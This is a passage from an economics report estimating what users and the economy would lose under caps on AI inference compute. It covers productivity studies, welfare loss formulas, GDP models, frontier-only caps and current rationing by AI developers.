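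Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests rose only about 1.7-fold. If the extra spending caused that whole increase, each additional pull request cost about $45 in tokens, probably less than an hour of an engineer's pay. A company might well keep buying at twice the price. But the $45 excludes the time coworkers spent checking the code, and He and colleagues stress that they did not measure the added code's value.

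The same study's main model gives a rough idea of the effect of a small cut: a developer with 20% less accumulated AI-written code would submit only about 0.6% fewer pull requests. The researchers trust the direction of this relationship more than its size, and the model's form assumes diminishing returns. Still, a 20% cut would probably remove less than 20% of the gain.

Much of the extra code also never reaches anyone. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Developers who adopted every generation of AI tools made 180% more commits (saved changes to code) but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. On four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps did not.

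Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows it, so the two are needed in nearly fixed proportions. More AI output adds little unless people can also do more of that work. Users might therefore lose little from a cut that only removed code waiting for review, while a deeper cut would also remove code that people had time to use.

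Their data leave out software that companies build for their own use, which may account for much of the value. In a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 80% of those who use AI at work think it has made them more productive. Yet only 37% said AI had added anything to their organization's operating profit, the same share as a year earlier.

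The other 63% could still lose something under a cap. Competition can turn savings into lower prices for customers, and workers can keep some of the benefit as an easier day. The survey also counts how many organizations report a gain without measuring its size, so the total gain could have grown while the share reporting one stayed flat.

### The loss from a partial cut

When higher prices ration compute under a cap, people first give up the uses that are worth least to them, so 20% of $183 billion, or about $37 billion, is the wrong estimate of the cost of a 20% cut.

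The survey shows that how much users would lose depends heavily on which of them a cap cuts off. In March 2026, the half of American users who valued AI least each valued it at no more than about $11 a month. If a cap cut off that half, they would together lose at most $8 billion a year, or under 5% of the total value to American users. If a lottery chose the half instead, the expected loss would be $86 billion a year.

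For paid use, we can estimate the loss from spending, the price elasticity of demand and the seller's margin. Suppose customers buy 100 units of AI output at $1 each, and a cap allows only 80. With an elasticity of 1, the price has to rise by about 20% to reduce demand to 80 units.

- The dropped units were worth between $1.00 and $1.20 each to the people who bought them. Those users paid $1, so they lose about 10 cents per unit on average, or $2 in total.
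- Sellers lose their margin on the same 20 units. At Anthropic's margin of 85 cents per dollar of revenue after serving costs, that comes to $17.

The whole loss is $19, or 19% of spending. For a cut of any fraction q, elasticity e and margin m, the rule is:

loss ÷ spending ≈ q² ÷ (2e) + m × q

The first term is the area of a triangle. Its base is the share of units lost, q, and its height is the price rise that makes users give them up, q ÷ e. Because q is squared, doubling a small cut quadruples this part of the loss. The second term counts as a loss because the units cost much less to produce than users were paying for them.

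The rule's $2 is the combined loss to everyone. Users would lose more, because they would also pay about 20 cents extra for each of the 80 units they kept. This $16 is scarcity rent, a transfer from users to sellers. Users would lose about $18 in total, and sellers would lose about $1 on net. The exact formula from the section on prices gives a 25% price rise instead of 20%, which raises users' loss to about $22 and leaves sellers $3 better off than without the cap.

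The rule may overstate the cost of small cuts, because it assumes that every unit is worth at least its price to its user. Many users don't pay by the unit. Subscribers pay a flat fee, and the company that He and colleagues studied set no limit on its developers' tokens, so some of the developers' requests may have been worth almost nothing.

### When the estimate is too low

Large cuts cause larger losses than the rule suggests, because the triangle is based on prices rising in a straight line. If elasticity stays constant, prices rise ever faster as supply shrinks. The table shows the total loss as a share of original spending, with an 85% margin.

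| Cut in use | Rule, elasticity 1 | Constant elasticity of 1 | Rule, elasticity 0.5 | Constant elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| 50% | 55% | 62% | 68% | 93% |
| 80% | 100% | 149% | 132% | 388% |

The rule works well for a 20% cut but badly for an 80% cut. The bottom row shouldn't be taken as a forecast either, because nobody has observed how people behave when 80% of AI use disappears.

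The rule also fails if something other than price decides who is served. When companies turn away requests at random during busy times, they are as likely to refuse a doctor's question about a drug interaction as a request for a limerick. Equal quotas would do less harm, because each person could save their quota for their most useful questions.

Growth is probably the most important omission. The fraction q should compare use under the cap with what use would have been without it. In the earlier example of a freeze on compute, demand tripled in a year and users got 40% less than they wanted. With an elasticity of 1, the loss would be about 42% of uncapped spending, which would be three times today's. If customers now spend $100 billion a year, they would lose about $126 billion in that one year.

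Some of the lost growth would be in uses that nobody can value yet. In a small survey in December 2024, the median user would have given up AI for 52 cents a month, compared with about $11 in March 2026. Anyone judging a cap by the earlier median would have concluded that the typical user had almost nothing to lose.

### Who would lose most

Estimates based on spending leave out people who use AI for free, who could lose a great deal. In the March survey, 74.5% of users had no paid subscription, which would be about 86 million Americans. Companies would probably cut them off first, as in the earlier Anthropic example.

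Free users don't seem to value AI much less than otherwise similar people who pay. After allowing for how often people use AI, what they use it for and who they are, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a paid subscription adds only about $3 a month to the median value people place on it. Regular use adds about $37. Ending free access would therefore remove many highly valued uses along with trivial ones.

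Higher prices would be hardest on people with low incomes. In the survey, income had little connection with how much people valued AI, but it affects how much they can pay. A tenant with an eviction notice may badly need help understanding the deadline and have no money for a lawyer, while a large company can keep summarizing its meetings at twice the price. The surveys show that people who use AI to find information or get practical guidance value it more than similar users who don't, but they don't measure whether people lack access to experts.

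Less experienced workers may also lose more than experienced ones. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-service workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled workers became faster and better, while the best workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. The evidence from software is more mixed. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity gains went mainly to novices, but He and colleagues found that at one company, AI raised output by similar amounts for engineers at every level, and managers gained most.

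Almost all of this evidence comes from rich countries, and no estimate here includes users in poorer ones. Collis concludes from earlier work on digital services that digitization reduces differences in welfare between countries. If free AI works the same way, ending it would hurt users in poorer countries more relative to their incomes.

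## How much economic output would be lost?

Halving AI use today would probably cut economic output by less than 1%. The loss would be about 7% to 9% if AI services grew to a tenth of the economy, and close to half if AI did all the essential work. These figures come from models that economists built for other purposes, because nobody seems to have published an estimate of how an inference cap would affect output.

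Output here means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. Unlike the estimates of what users would lose, GDP leaves out the benefit of free chatbots. When a carmaker pays for AI, GDP counts the cars but doesn't count the AI separately. A cap could lower GDP by taking away AI services and by stopping data center construction.

### Small savings on a small share of work

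Task-based models treat the economy as a long list of tasks, such as checking an invoice or painting a wall. AI raises output by doing some of them more cheaply. The best-known example is Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. The theorem lets Acemoglu estimate the gain with one multiplication:

gain in productivity ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI does × average cost saving on those tasks

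Acemoglu estimates that 4.6% of US job tasks will be worth automating with AI within ten years. He combines a study that found about 20% of tasks exposed to AI with another that found about 23% of exposed tasks worth automating in that time. He also estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which implies an average cost saving of about 14% on the automated tasks. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, GDP would rise by 1.1% to 1.6%, partly because companies would also invest more.

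In this model, even a total ban on AI ten years from now would reduce output by only the 1.1% to 1.6% that AI had added, because people did these tasks before AI and could do them again. Halving AI use would reduce output by less than half that amount if companies first gave up the uses that saved them least.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. This objection is strongest for scientific research, where a discovery can raise output in industries that never use AI.

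The inputs are also getting old. The 23% figure comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, not language models. American workers say AI saves them 2.2% of their work hours. Because labor earns roughly 60% of national income, putting all that time into equally useful work would raise output by about 1.3%, already twice Acemoglu's limit for the whole decade.

In the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, Acemoglu argues that even his own estimate may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, while later gains must come from tasks where success depends on context and is hard to measure.

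### Compute that automates one task after another

Other forecasts are far higher. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists estimates of 0.25% to 0.6% from the OECD, 0.29% from the European Central Bank, and 30% from Epoch AI.

The Epoch AI figure comes from a model called GATE, which simulates how spending on AI could automate the economy. *GATE* (2025) describes a loop:

1. The economy spends part of its output on chips and on research into better chips and software.
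2. Developers train larger models, which can do a larger share of all tasks.
3. The remaining compute runs those models, which adds "digital workers" to each automated task.
4. Output rises and pays for more chips.

The number of digital workers on a task is the inference compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. If matching one bookkeeper took 10^15 FLOP/s, then 10^20 FLOP/s would supply 100,000 digital bookkeepers, and a cap that halved the compute would leave 50,000. GATE assumes that tasks complement each other, so a thousand times as many legal briefs would add little output if the number of judges stayed the same.

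In GATE, an AI model can do harder tasks by running longer, so an inference cap would reduce both the number of digital workers and the range of tasks AI can do. Developers could recover some of the lost tasks by moving compute to training, because a larger model needs less inference for difficult work.

The biggest effect would come later, as lower output left less money for new chips. Suppose an economy would grow by 30% a year without a cap and by 2% with one. The capped economy would be 22% smaller than the uncapped one after one year and 52% smaller after three. These losses are not GATE results, but they show how a model with fast growth can make a cap look extremely expensive.

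The 30% depends on enormous investment. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the best amount to invest in AI in 2025, according to GATE, was $25 trillion, roughly 50 times what the largest cloud companies spent on all buildings and equipment that year. One reason the figure is so high is that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do much of their work.

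The gap could mean that the world invests far too little in AI, as Epoch AI suggests, or that the model is wrong. GATE assumes a single planner who invests on behalf of every household, so it has no competing companies and no prices. It also ignores shortages of training data and assumes that workers who lose a task to AI either find another at once or never work again. Its omission of any effect of AI on research outside AI may instead cause it to understate growth. The paper discusses all of these limitations. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* says that the model still needs calibrating with real-world data.

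### Output in proportion to compute

The third kind of model starts after AI can do every kind of useful work, given enough compute. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as live entertainment, does not. Restrepo shows that as compute becomes abundant, AI takes over all the bottleneck work and people may keep some of the rest. Output is then approximately:

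Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to replicate what people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. The formula leaves out a small term for work that only people still do.

Halving compute would reduce output by 25% if Q equaled H and by 45% if Q were nine times H. The loss approaches 50% as Q grows. Losses this large could be an argument against ever capping compute in such an economy, but owners of compute would also receive nearly all of its income.

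The world is a long way from that point. Restrepo uses 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s for the computing power of one person. At the lowest figure, H for eight billion people is 8×10^24 FLOP/s. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 provide about 2×10^22 FLOP/s, so compute would have to grow 400-fold to equal H. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, that would take about six years, or more than thirteen at the highest figure for one person. Reaching that point would also require AI that can do all the work, which does not yet exist.

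A cap that halved compute could eventually reduce output by more than half if AI also did scientific research. In Restrepo's extended model, long-run growth in output is the growth rate of compute times (1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, output grows with the square of compute, so an economy held at half the compute it would otherwise have would eventually produce a quarter as much. The loss would build up over many years because a cap wouldn't erase existing discoveries.

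These results depend on strong assumptions. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can replace any worker, including a nurse or a therapist, and that compute grows without limit. He does not model who pays for the chips. Since May 2025 he has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which the paper discloses.

### Halving AI services

To compare the three approaches, suppose the economy combines AI services with everything else, and a cap halves the AI services while everything else stays the same. Two numbers determine the loss. One is s, the share of output spent on AI services before the cap. The other is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can replace AI with other things, such as staff or ordinary software.

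Output after the cap, as a fraction of output before it, is:

[s × 0.5^r + (1 − s)]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, output falls to 0.5^s of its earlier level. When σ is 0.5, it falls to 1 ÷ (1 + s). If AI makes up 10% of the economy and σ is 0.5, output falls to 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 91% of its earlier level.

| AI's share of output | Loss if AI is fully replaceable | Loss if σ = 1 | Loss if σ = 0.5 |
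|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 50% | 25% | 29% | 33% |
| 90% | 45% | 46% | 47% |

The "fully replaceable" column matches Restrepo's formula, with people as the replacement. GATE is closer to the last column because its tasks depend on each other, but workers moving back into automated tasks would reduce the loss. Acemoglu's estimates fall near or below the top row.

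When AI is a small part of the economy, σ nearly equals the price elasticity of demand, and values from 0.5 to somewhat above 1 seemed plausible for that elasticity. Demirer and colleagues estimated a σ of 0.25 for software. If that value held across an economy where AI was 10% of output, about 16% of output would be lost.

The top row is closest to the present. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion, or 0.2% of US GDP of roughly $30 trillion. Some of that revenue comes from other countries. Four companies of that size would total less than 1% of GDP.

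The table shows that AI's share of the economy affects the loss much more than σ does. Halving AI use would cost the United States $210 billion to $300 billion a year if AI were 1% of the economy, and $2.0 trillion to $2.7 trillion if it were 10%. A fixed cap would cost even more, because the cut would deepen as demand grew. If AI were 10% of the economy and the cap allowed only a quarter of the AI use people wanted, the loss would be 13% of output when σ is 1 and 23% when σ is 0.5.

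The formula is misleading for the deepest cuts. With σ at 1 or below, it predicts that output would fall to zero without AI, but the economy worked without chatbots in 2021. Restrepo points out that a group of people could always leave the AI economy and produce things as they did before, so AI can't make workers as a whole worse off. By the same reasoning, output after a cap couldn't fall below what people could produce without AI.

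The floor weakens over time, though. An insurer that replaced its claims department with AI agents ten years ago could not rehire the same people the day after a cap took effect. The cost of a cap therefore depends on how many companies still have staff who can do the work, which none of the three models includes.

### Lost spending if construction stops

A limit on new chips or data centers would also remove a large source of spending. That loss would be immediate, while the loss of AI services would grow as AI spreads.

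Some estimates of how much AI investment adds to growth are far too high because they ignore imports. If an American company buys a $100 server assembled in Mexico, GDP statistics add $100 to investment and subtract $100 for imports, so American GDP doesn't change. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, quote the economist Jason Furman's calculation that information processing equipment and software made up 92% of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025. After subtracting imported technology, they find that these investments supplied only about 20% of GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025.

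| Period | Contribution before subtracting imports | After |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | More than 1 percentage point | About 0.3 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | About 1.2 points | 0.73 points |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth over the year | 36% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Large | Close to zero |

The first row is from Carpinelli and colleagues. The second uses Federal Reserve economists' estimates from Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in that quarter, and imported computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The third row is from the Dutch bank ING. The last is from Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), which finds that AI investment added about as much as AI imports subtracted. The sources define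 AI investment differently, and some include ordinary software, so the rows don't form a trend.

GDP statistics subtract imports of AI equipment but also count the same equipment as investment. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reports that AI imports took about 1.5 points off US growth in the third quarter, but it is mistaken to conclude from this that AI investment is holding the economy back. The quarter was also unusual, since companies were buying early to avoid a tariff that started in December.

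These figures measure how much spending grew, so they understate the loss if spending stopped. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend about $730 billion this year, or 2.4% of US GDP. If half of that pays for American work, such as pouring concrete and installing cooling systems, a complete stop would directly remove about 1.2% of US GDP. The rest of the loss would fall on countries that make the equipment, such as Taiwan, Mexico and Vietnam.

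Other spending would replace some of the lost output. Baker argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that data centers are taking construction workers and chips away from other projects, and that investment in other buildings has fallen since the start of 2025. If data center construction stopped, some of those workers could build apartments instead. The Federal Reserve could also cut interest rates, which would help housing, a sector that Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) describes as weak and sensitive to interest rates.

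Falling share prices would reduce output further. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* cites research that attributes about half of the 2% growth in consumption in 2025 to rising household wealth. Consumption is about two-thirds of the US economy, so if wealth had stayed flat, GDP growth would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. A treaty that caused a crash in technology shares could therefore reduce spending even among people who don't use AI.

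The effect on output of a drop in spending usually fades after a few years, as workers and money move elsewhere, but the loss of AI services would last as long as the cap. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. On those figures, the value of services lost to a ban on new racks would exceed the lost construction spending after one year. The rents are list prices and assume full use, though, and large customers usually pay less.

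### What a model of a cap would need

The closest published models do not estimate how much economic output a cap on inference compute would lose. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) simulates a 36-month pause that two rivals both observe, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) simulates a 12-month pause by one lab. Both measure the result as a change in the risk of catastrophe rather than in GDP. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) shows that companies would use fewer FLOP if they had to hold tradable allowances, but it calculates only the companies' own gains and losses.

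*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that even a limit of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half of the software advances it catalogs. That suggests software would keep improving under a cap.

GATE is probably the best starting point for a full estimate, because users can already cap its largest training runs or tax its hardware. Its authors have published no result for a cap on inference. To get one, someone would need to add a limit on total inference and a market with prices, then measure several things that are now mostly guesses:

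- AI's share of costs in each industry
- how easily each industry could replace AI, ideally from a real price rise or a long outage
- how quickly people could take back work that AI had been doing
- how developers would divide scarce compute between customers and their own research

A cap could also reduce growth for years afterward by slowing AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats inference as an input to AI research that could become a bottleneck, and recommends that developers publish how they split research spending among people, data, experiments and inference. It roughly estimates that each one-point rise in a general index of AI capability makes AI research about 9% more productive. At 15% or more, AI progress would speed up without any additional people or chips. The figure has been rising, and if it passed 15%,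 the output gap between an economy without a cap and a capped one would grow much faster than a model based on today's data would predict.

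## Would a cap on only the largest models cost less?

A frontier-only cap would probably cost users much less than a deep cut in all inference, because people who lost the best model could switch to the next best. They would lose the difference in value between the two, plus the trouble of switching. That difference is small for many everyday tasks and very large for tasks that only the best model can do. The companies that sell the best models could lose a lot of revenue even if users lost little.

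### What customers pay for better models

Anthropic sells Claude in four tiers (Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. There seems to be no public breakdown of revenue by tier for Anthropic or any other developer. The closest figure is that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, but this includes new small models, which a cap on only the largest models would not affect.

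Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to many companies' models, offers a more direct comparison. In August 2026, open models handled more than half of the text on the platform, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Since Anthropic's models must have handled less than half of the text, customers paid at least 1.8 times as much per unit of text for them as for open models. Developers may be sending routine work to cheaper models and difficult work to Anthropic's, though these figures don't show which tasks went where.

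Some business customers want to spend less on the best models. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, saying some open models are as good "without the price tag". Developers have responded by cutting prices. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI cut the price of one model fivefold in July and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September.

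Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter is a poor guide to what a frontier-only cap would cost it. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, which thezvi attributes partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to rivals'. A treaty would hold every developer to the same ceiling, so customers would have no better rival to turn to.

### The difference in value between two models

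Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose a customer pays $2 for a task on Opus that Kimi would attempt for $1. The customer presumably thinks the answer from Opus is worth at least $1 more. If a cap barred Opus and the customer switched to Kimi, the customer would lose that extra value but save $1. Anthropic would lose $2 of revenue and Moonshot would gain $1. If the two models cost the same to run, the total loss would be the difference in value between the two answers.

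As an illustration, the table applies this to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. It assumes that customers replace every barred model with a permitted one that costs the same to run.

| Share of revenue from barred models | Replacement worth 20 cents less per dollar spent | 50 cents less | $1 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.7 billion | $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 50% | $1.7 billion | $4.3 billion | $8.5 billion |
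| 80% | $2.7 billion | $6.8 billion | $13.6 billion |

The earlier estimates with an elasticity of 1 imply a loss of about $3.2 billion if a total cap cut all paid use of Claude by 20%, and about $10.5 billion if it cut use by half. The frontier-only cap costs less than the 50% cut in every case except the bottom right. Whether it costs less than the 20% cut depends on the assumptions. If the barred models earned half of revenue, it would cost less than the 20% cut only if the replacements were worth at most 38 cents less per dollar.

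The price of Kimi suggests a loss of at least 50 cents per dollar for customers who know about it and still choose Opus. But some of them may stay because switching is costly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that a lead on benchmarks halves within six to 12 months but that switching costs last, because companies have built Claude Code into their software testing and compliance systems. Anthropic could run a permitted model inside Claude Code and keep many of those customers.

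The two caps would also have opposite effects on prices. A total cap creates scarcity, which lets sellers charge more. A frontier-only cap leaves the supply of permitted models unlimited, and every seller's best model would be close to the same ceiling. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open models can set the price for everyone without winning much of the market. The premium for having the best model would therefore shrink, and users would recover part of their loss through lower prices. A developer that cared only about profit might prefer a total cap.

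### Tasks that an older model can't do

The table doesn't apply to work where a slightly worse model is useless. Suppose an agent has to get 50 steps right in a row to repair a program. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of jobs, while one that does so 95% of the time finishes only 8%.

Running the weaker agent repeatedly would help only if someone could recognize a correct repair. The weaker agent would need 13 attempts on average per success, compared with 1.7 for the better agent. At half the price per attempt, each successful repair would still cost almost four times as much. The repeated attempts would also use more inference, which a frontier-only cap does not limit.

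The closest real case occurred in summer 2026, when Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its top models. Jan Karstens, technology chief at the software company Avantra, says in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. He says teams that had planned for losing any model barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. This is one executive's impression, and customers could still use other companies' best models, whereas a treaty would restrict those too.

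Losing an AI supplier altogether sounds much worse than a cap on only the largest models, which would let the supplier keep selling its smaller ones. In a poll of 500 US executives by Zapier, which sells automation software, 47% said their companies would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day.

### How soon would permitted models catch up?

Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average, Hürriyet Daily News reports. If permitted models caught up with barred ones as quickly, users would lose only a few months of progress, and only temporarily. But the estimate compares open models with closed ones, not small with large. Many open models are very large, and a cap based on size would bar some of them too.

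Developers of open models may also depend on the better models they are trying to match. They can train their own models on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation. Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation of Claude, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. If a cap took the best models off the market, others could no longer copy them this way, and models under the cap would probably improve more slowly.

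Better training methods would still improve models under a fixed size limit. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how long a developer would need to match a larger model while staying within the limit. The tenfold row uses a value chosen from within that range.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | To match a model with 10 times the training compute | To match one with 100 times |
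|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

The gaps are sometimes smaller than this. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train, five times their proposed limit on new training. Developers could match it within the limit after about 18 months at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress and five months at the fastest. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to improve models at the limit, so they would also restrict algorithm research.

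As smaller models caught up with the largest ones, users would lose less from the cap, but it would also remove less risk. The cap is most useful when only the largest models have dangerous abilities and smaller ones can handle most ordinary work.

### The case for a narrow cap

A frontier-only cap would cost most users less and require fewer decisions about how to ration compute. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each generated at least $100,000 of revenue over the past year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. A tight total cap would force Anthropic or a regulator to decide how much each of them could use. Under a frontier-only cap, they could all use permitted models as much as they liked, and free chatbots could keep running.

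Inspectors might also have fewer companies to watch, since only a handful train the very largest models. That advantage depends on those companies keeping their models private. Meta has published Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to Patience. If a treaty's cap covered a model like that, inspectors would have to look for it in offices and homes.

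### The case against

A size limit would give developers a reason to build the best model they could just below it. Aguirre expects something like this and sees it as mostly good. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he suggests that a developer with a fixed amount of compute might use half for general training and half to make the model extremely good at a narrow range of tasks. This could produce a better product for a law firm or a hospital, but it could also produce a model that is better than any person at finding weaknesses in computer systems and still within the treaty's compute limit.

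A model's size is an especially poor guide to its narrow abilities. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 1/100,000 as much compute to train as OpenAI's GPT-4. Scientists value AlphaFold highly, but a limit aimed at large general models would miss a dangerous system of the same size.

Developers could also get more from a permitted model by running it for longer or running many copies at once. For many jobs, a thousand copies of a decent model could replace one excellent model. A cap on only the largest models would not limit either practice, so total inference might even rise.

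A limit on tested ability, like the one in Plan A, would not weaken as training improved. But it would depend on good tests, and Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to convert into a level of risk.

### Would the remaining industry still be large?

Aguirre argues that AI would still be an enormous industry under compute caps, because companies would invest in making smaller systems better, more varied and more specialized. He also cites the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that models of about GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth.

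The revenue evidence supports Aguirre's claim about size. If a cap eliminated two-thirds of Anthropic's $68 billion annualized revenue and customers spent none of that money on permitted models, the remaining $23 billion would still be about five times its 2025 revenue. Many customers would buy the next best model instead, so the company would probably keep more.

But Anthropic's contracts imply that it will spend more than four times that $23 billion on compute each year this decade. Even a very large industry can be much too small to justify the data centers its investors are paying for.

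Webb's claim is harder to test. Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue growth came after GPT-4, and most of its customers' money goes to recent models, but nobody knows how much companies would have learned to do with GPT-4 if nothing better had appeared.

Aguirre's forecast also depends on where the smaller models come from. He points out that companies already distill small models from large ones to save on inference. But under his rule for counting compute, a small model distilled from one above the limit would break the limit too, so developers would have to make good small models without distilling them from models above the limit.

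### Free inference until a dangerous model exists

Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, would leave inference unrestricted unless someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments would then monitor inference. They could look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Inspectors would also have to find and watch even small groups of chips.

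Monitoring would start even if the developer never released the model. Deleting it would not help much, because the developer could not prove to other governments that no copies remained. The parameters of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips. If the dangerous model leaked and could run on unmonitored chips, stopping people from using it might become effectively impossible.

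Governments would probably disagree about when that point had come. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a directly harmful successor. According to Financial Express, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Writing code is only part of AI research, but some governments might argue that unrestricted inference should already have ended.

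The early stage of this plan would cost users little, since they would keep every model they already had. The later stage could be extremely expensive. Barnett says that if governments didn't trust chip monitoring, they might as a last resort switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. Users would then lose the small models along with the large ones.

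## Which uses would be served first?

Unless governments stepped in, developers would decide whom to serve under a cap. Their choices in recent shortages suggest they would put their own research first, then customers who pay well, then everyone else. Tradable permits look better for most uses because they move capacity to the people who value it most and pay those who give it up. They would work badly in an emergency, when nobody has time to trade, so governments would probably want a short list of protected uses as well.

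### How developers ration now

Anthropic has rationed its scarce compute mainly through usage limits. Claude subscribers have a five-hour allowance and a weekly one. In late March 2026, Anthropic made the five-hour allowance run out faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026). An Anthropic engineer estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they wouldn't have hit before. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the change affected subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan most and made a real difference to only about 2% of those on the top plan.

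Anthropic had already rewarded off-peak use by doubling the five-hour allowance outside peak hours for two weeks that month, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Moving work to quiet hours uses chips that would otherwise sit idle. This would help under a cap on the number of chips but not under a cap on total FLOP, because a job takes the same number of operations at any hour.

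The shortage eased in May, when Anthropic leased all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic then doubled the five-hour limits for its coding agent on paid plans and dropped the agent's peak-hour rule. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the shortage had also led to a shift toward usage-based pricing. A cap on total capacity would not have blocked this deal, because the data center already existed, but it would have made such deals almost the only way for a developer to grow.

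Access to Claude now depends more on the subscriber's plan. In October, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers who pay $200 a month, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026) reports that Pro subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on the top Fable models under an offer that ended on November 17.

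In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close its video generator, Sora. CNN reports that the company said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. OpenAI had already limited free users to six videos a day in late 2025, and TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* quotes the head of Sora saying "Our GPUs are melting". The decision to close Sora also ended a deal in which Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Compute was probably not the only reason for the decision, since downloads had fallen 45% by January.

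OpenAI later put ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, under one shared allowance. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* describes a subscriber who used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes by asking for an analysis of a file. People who run out can buy $4 of credits or move from the $20 plan to the $200 one.

Large customers also ration AI among their own staff. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) describes companies that now limit their engineers' use. A cap would lead to more such rationing, and an engineer's access might then depend more on how a manager divides the company's allowance than on the treaty's terms.

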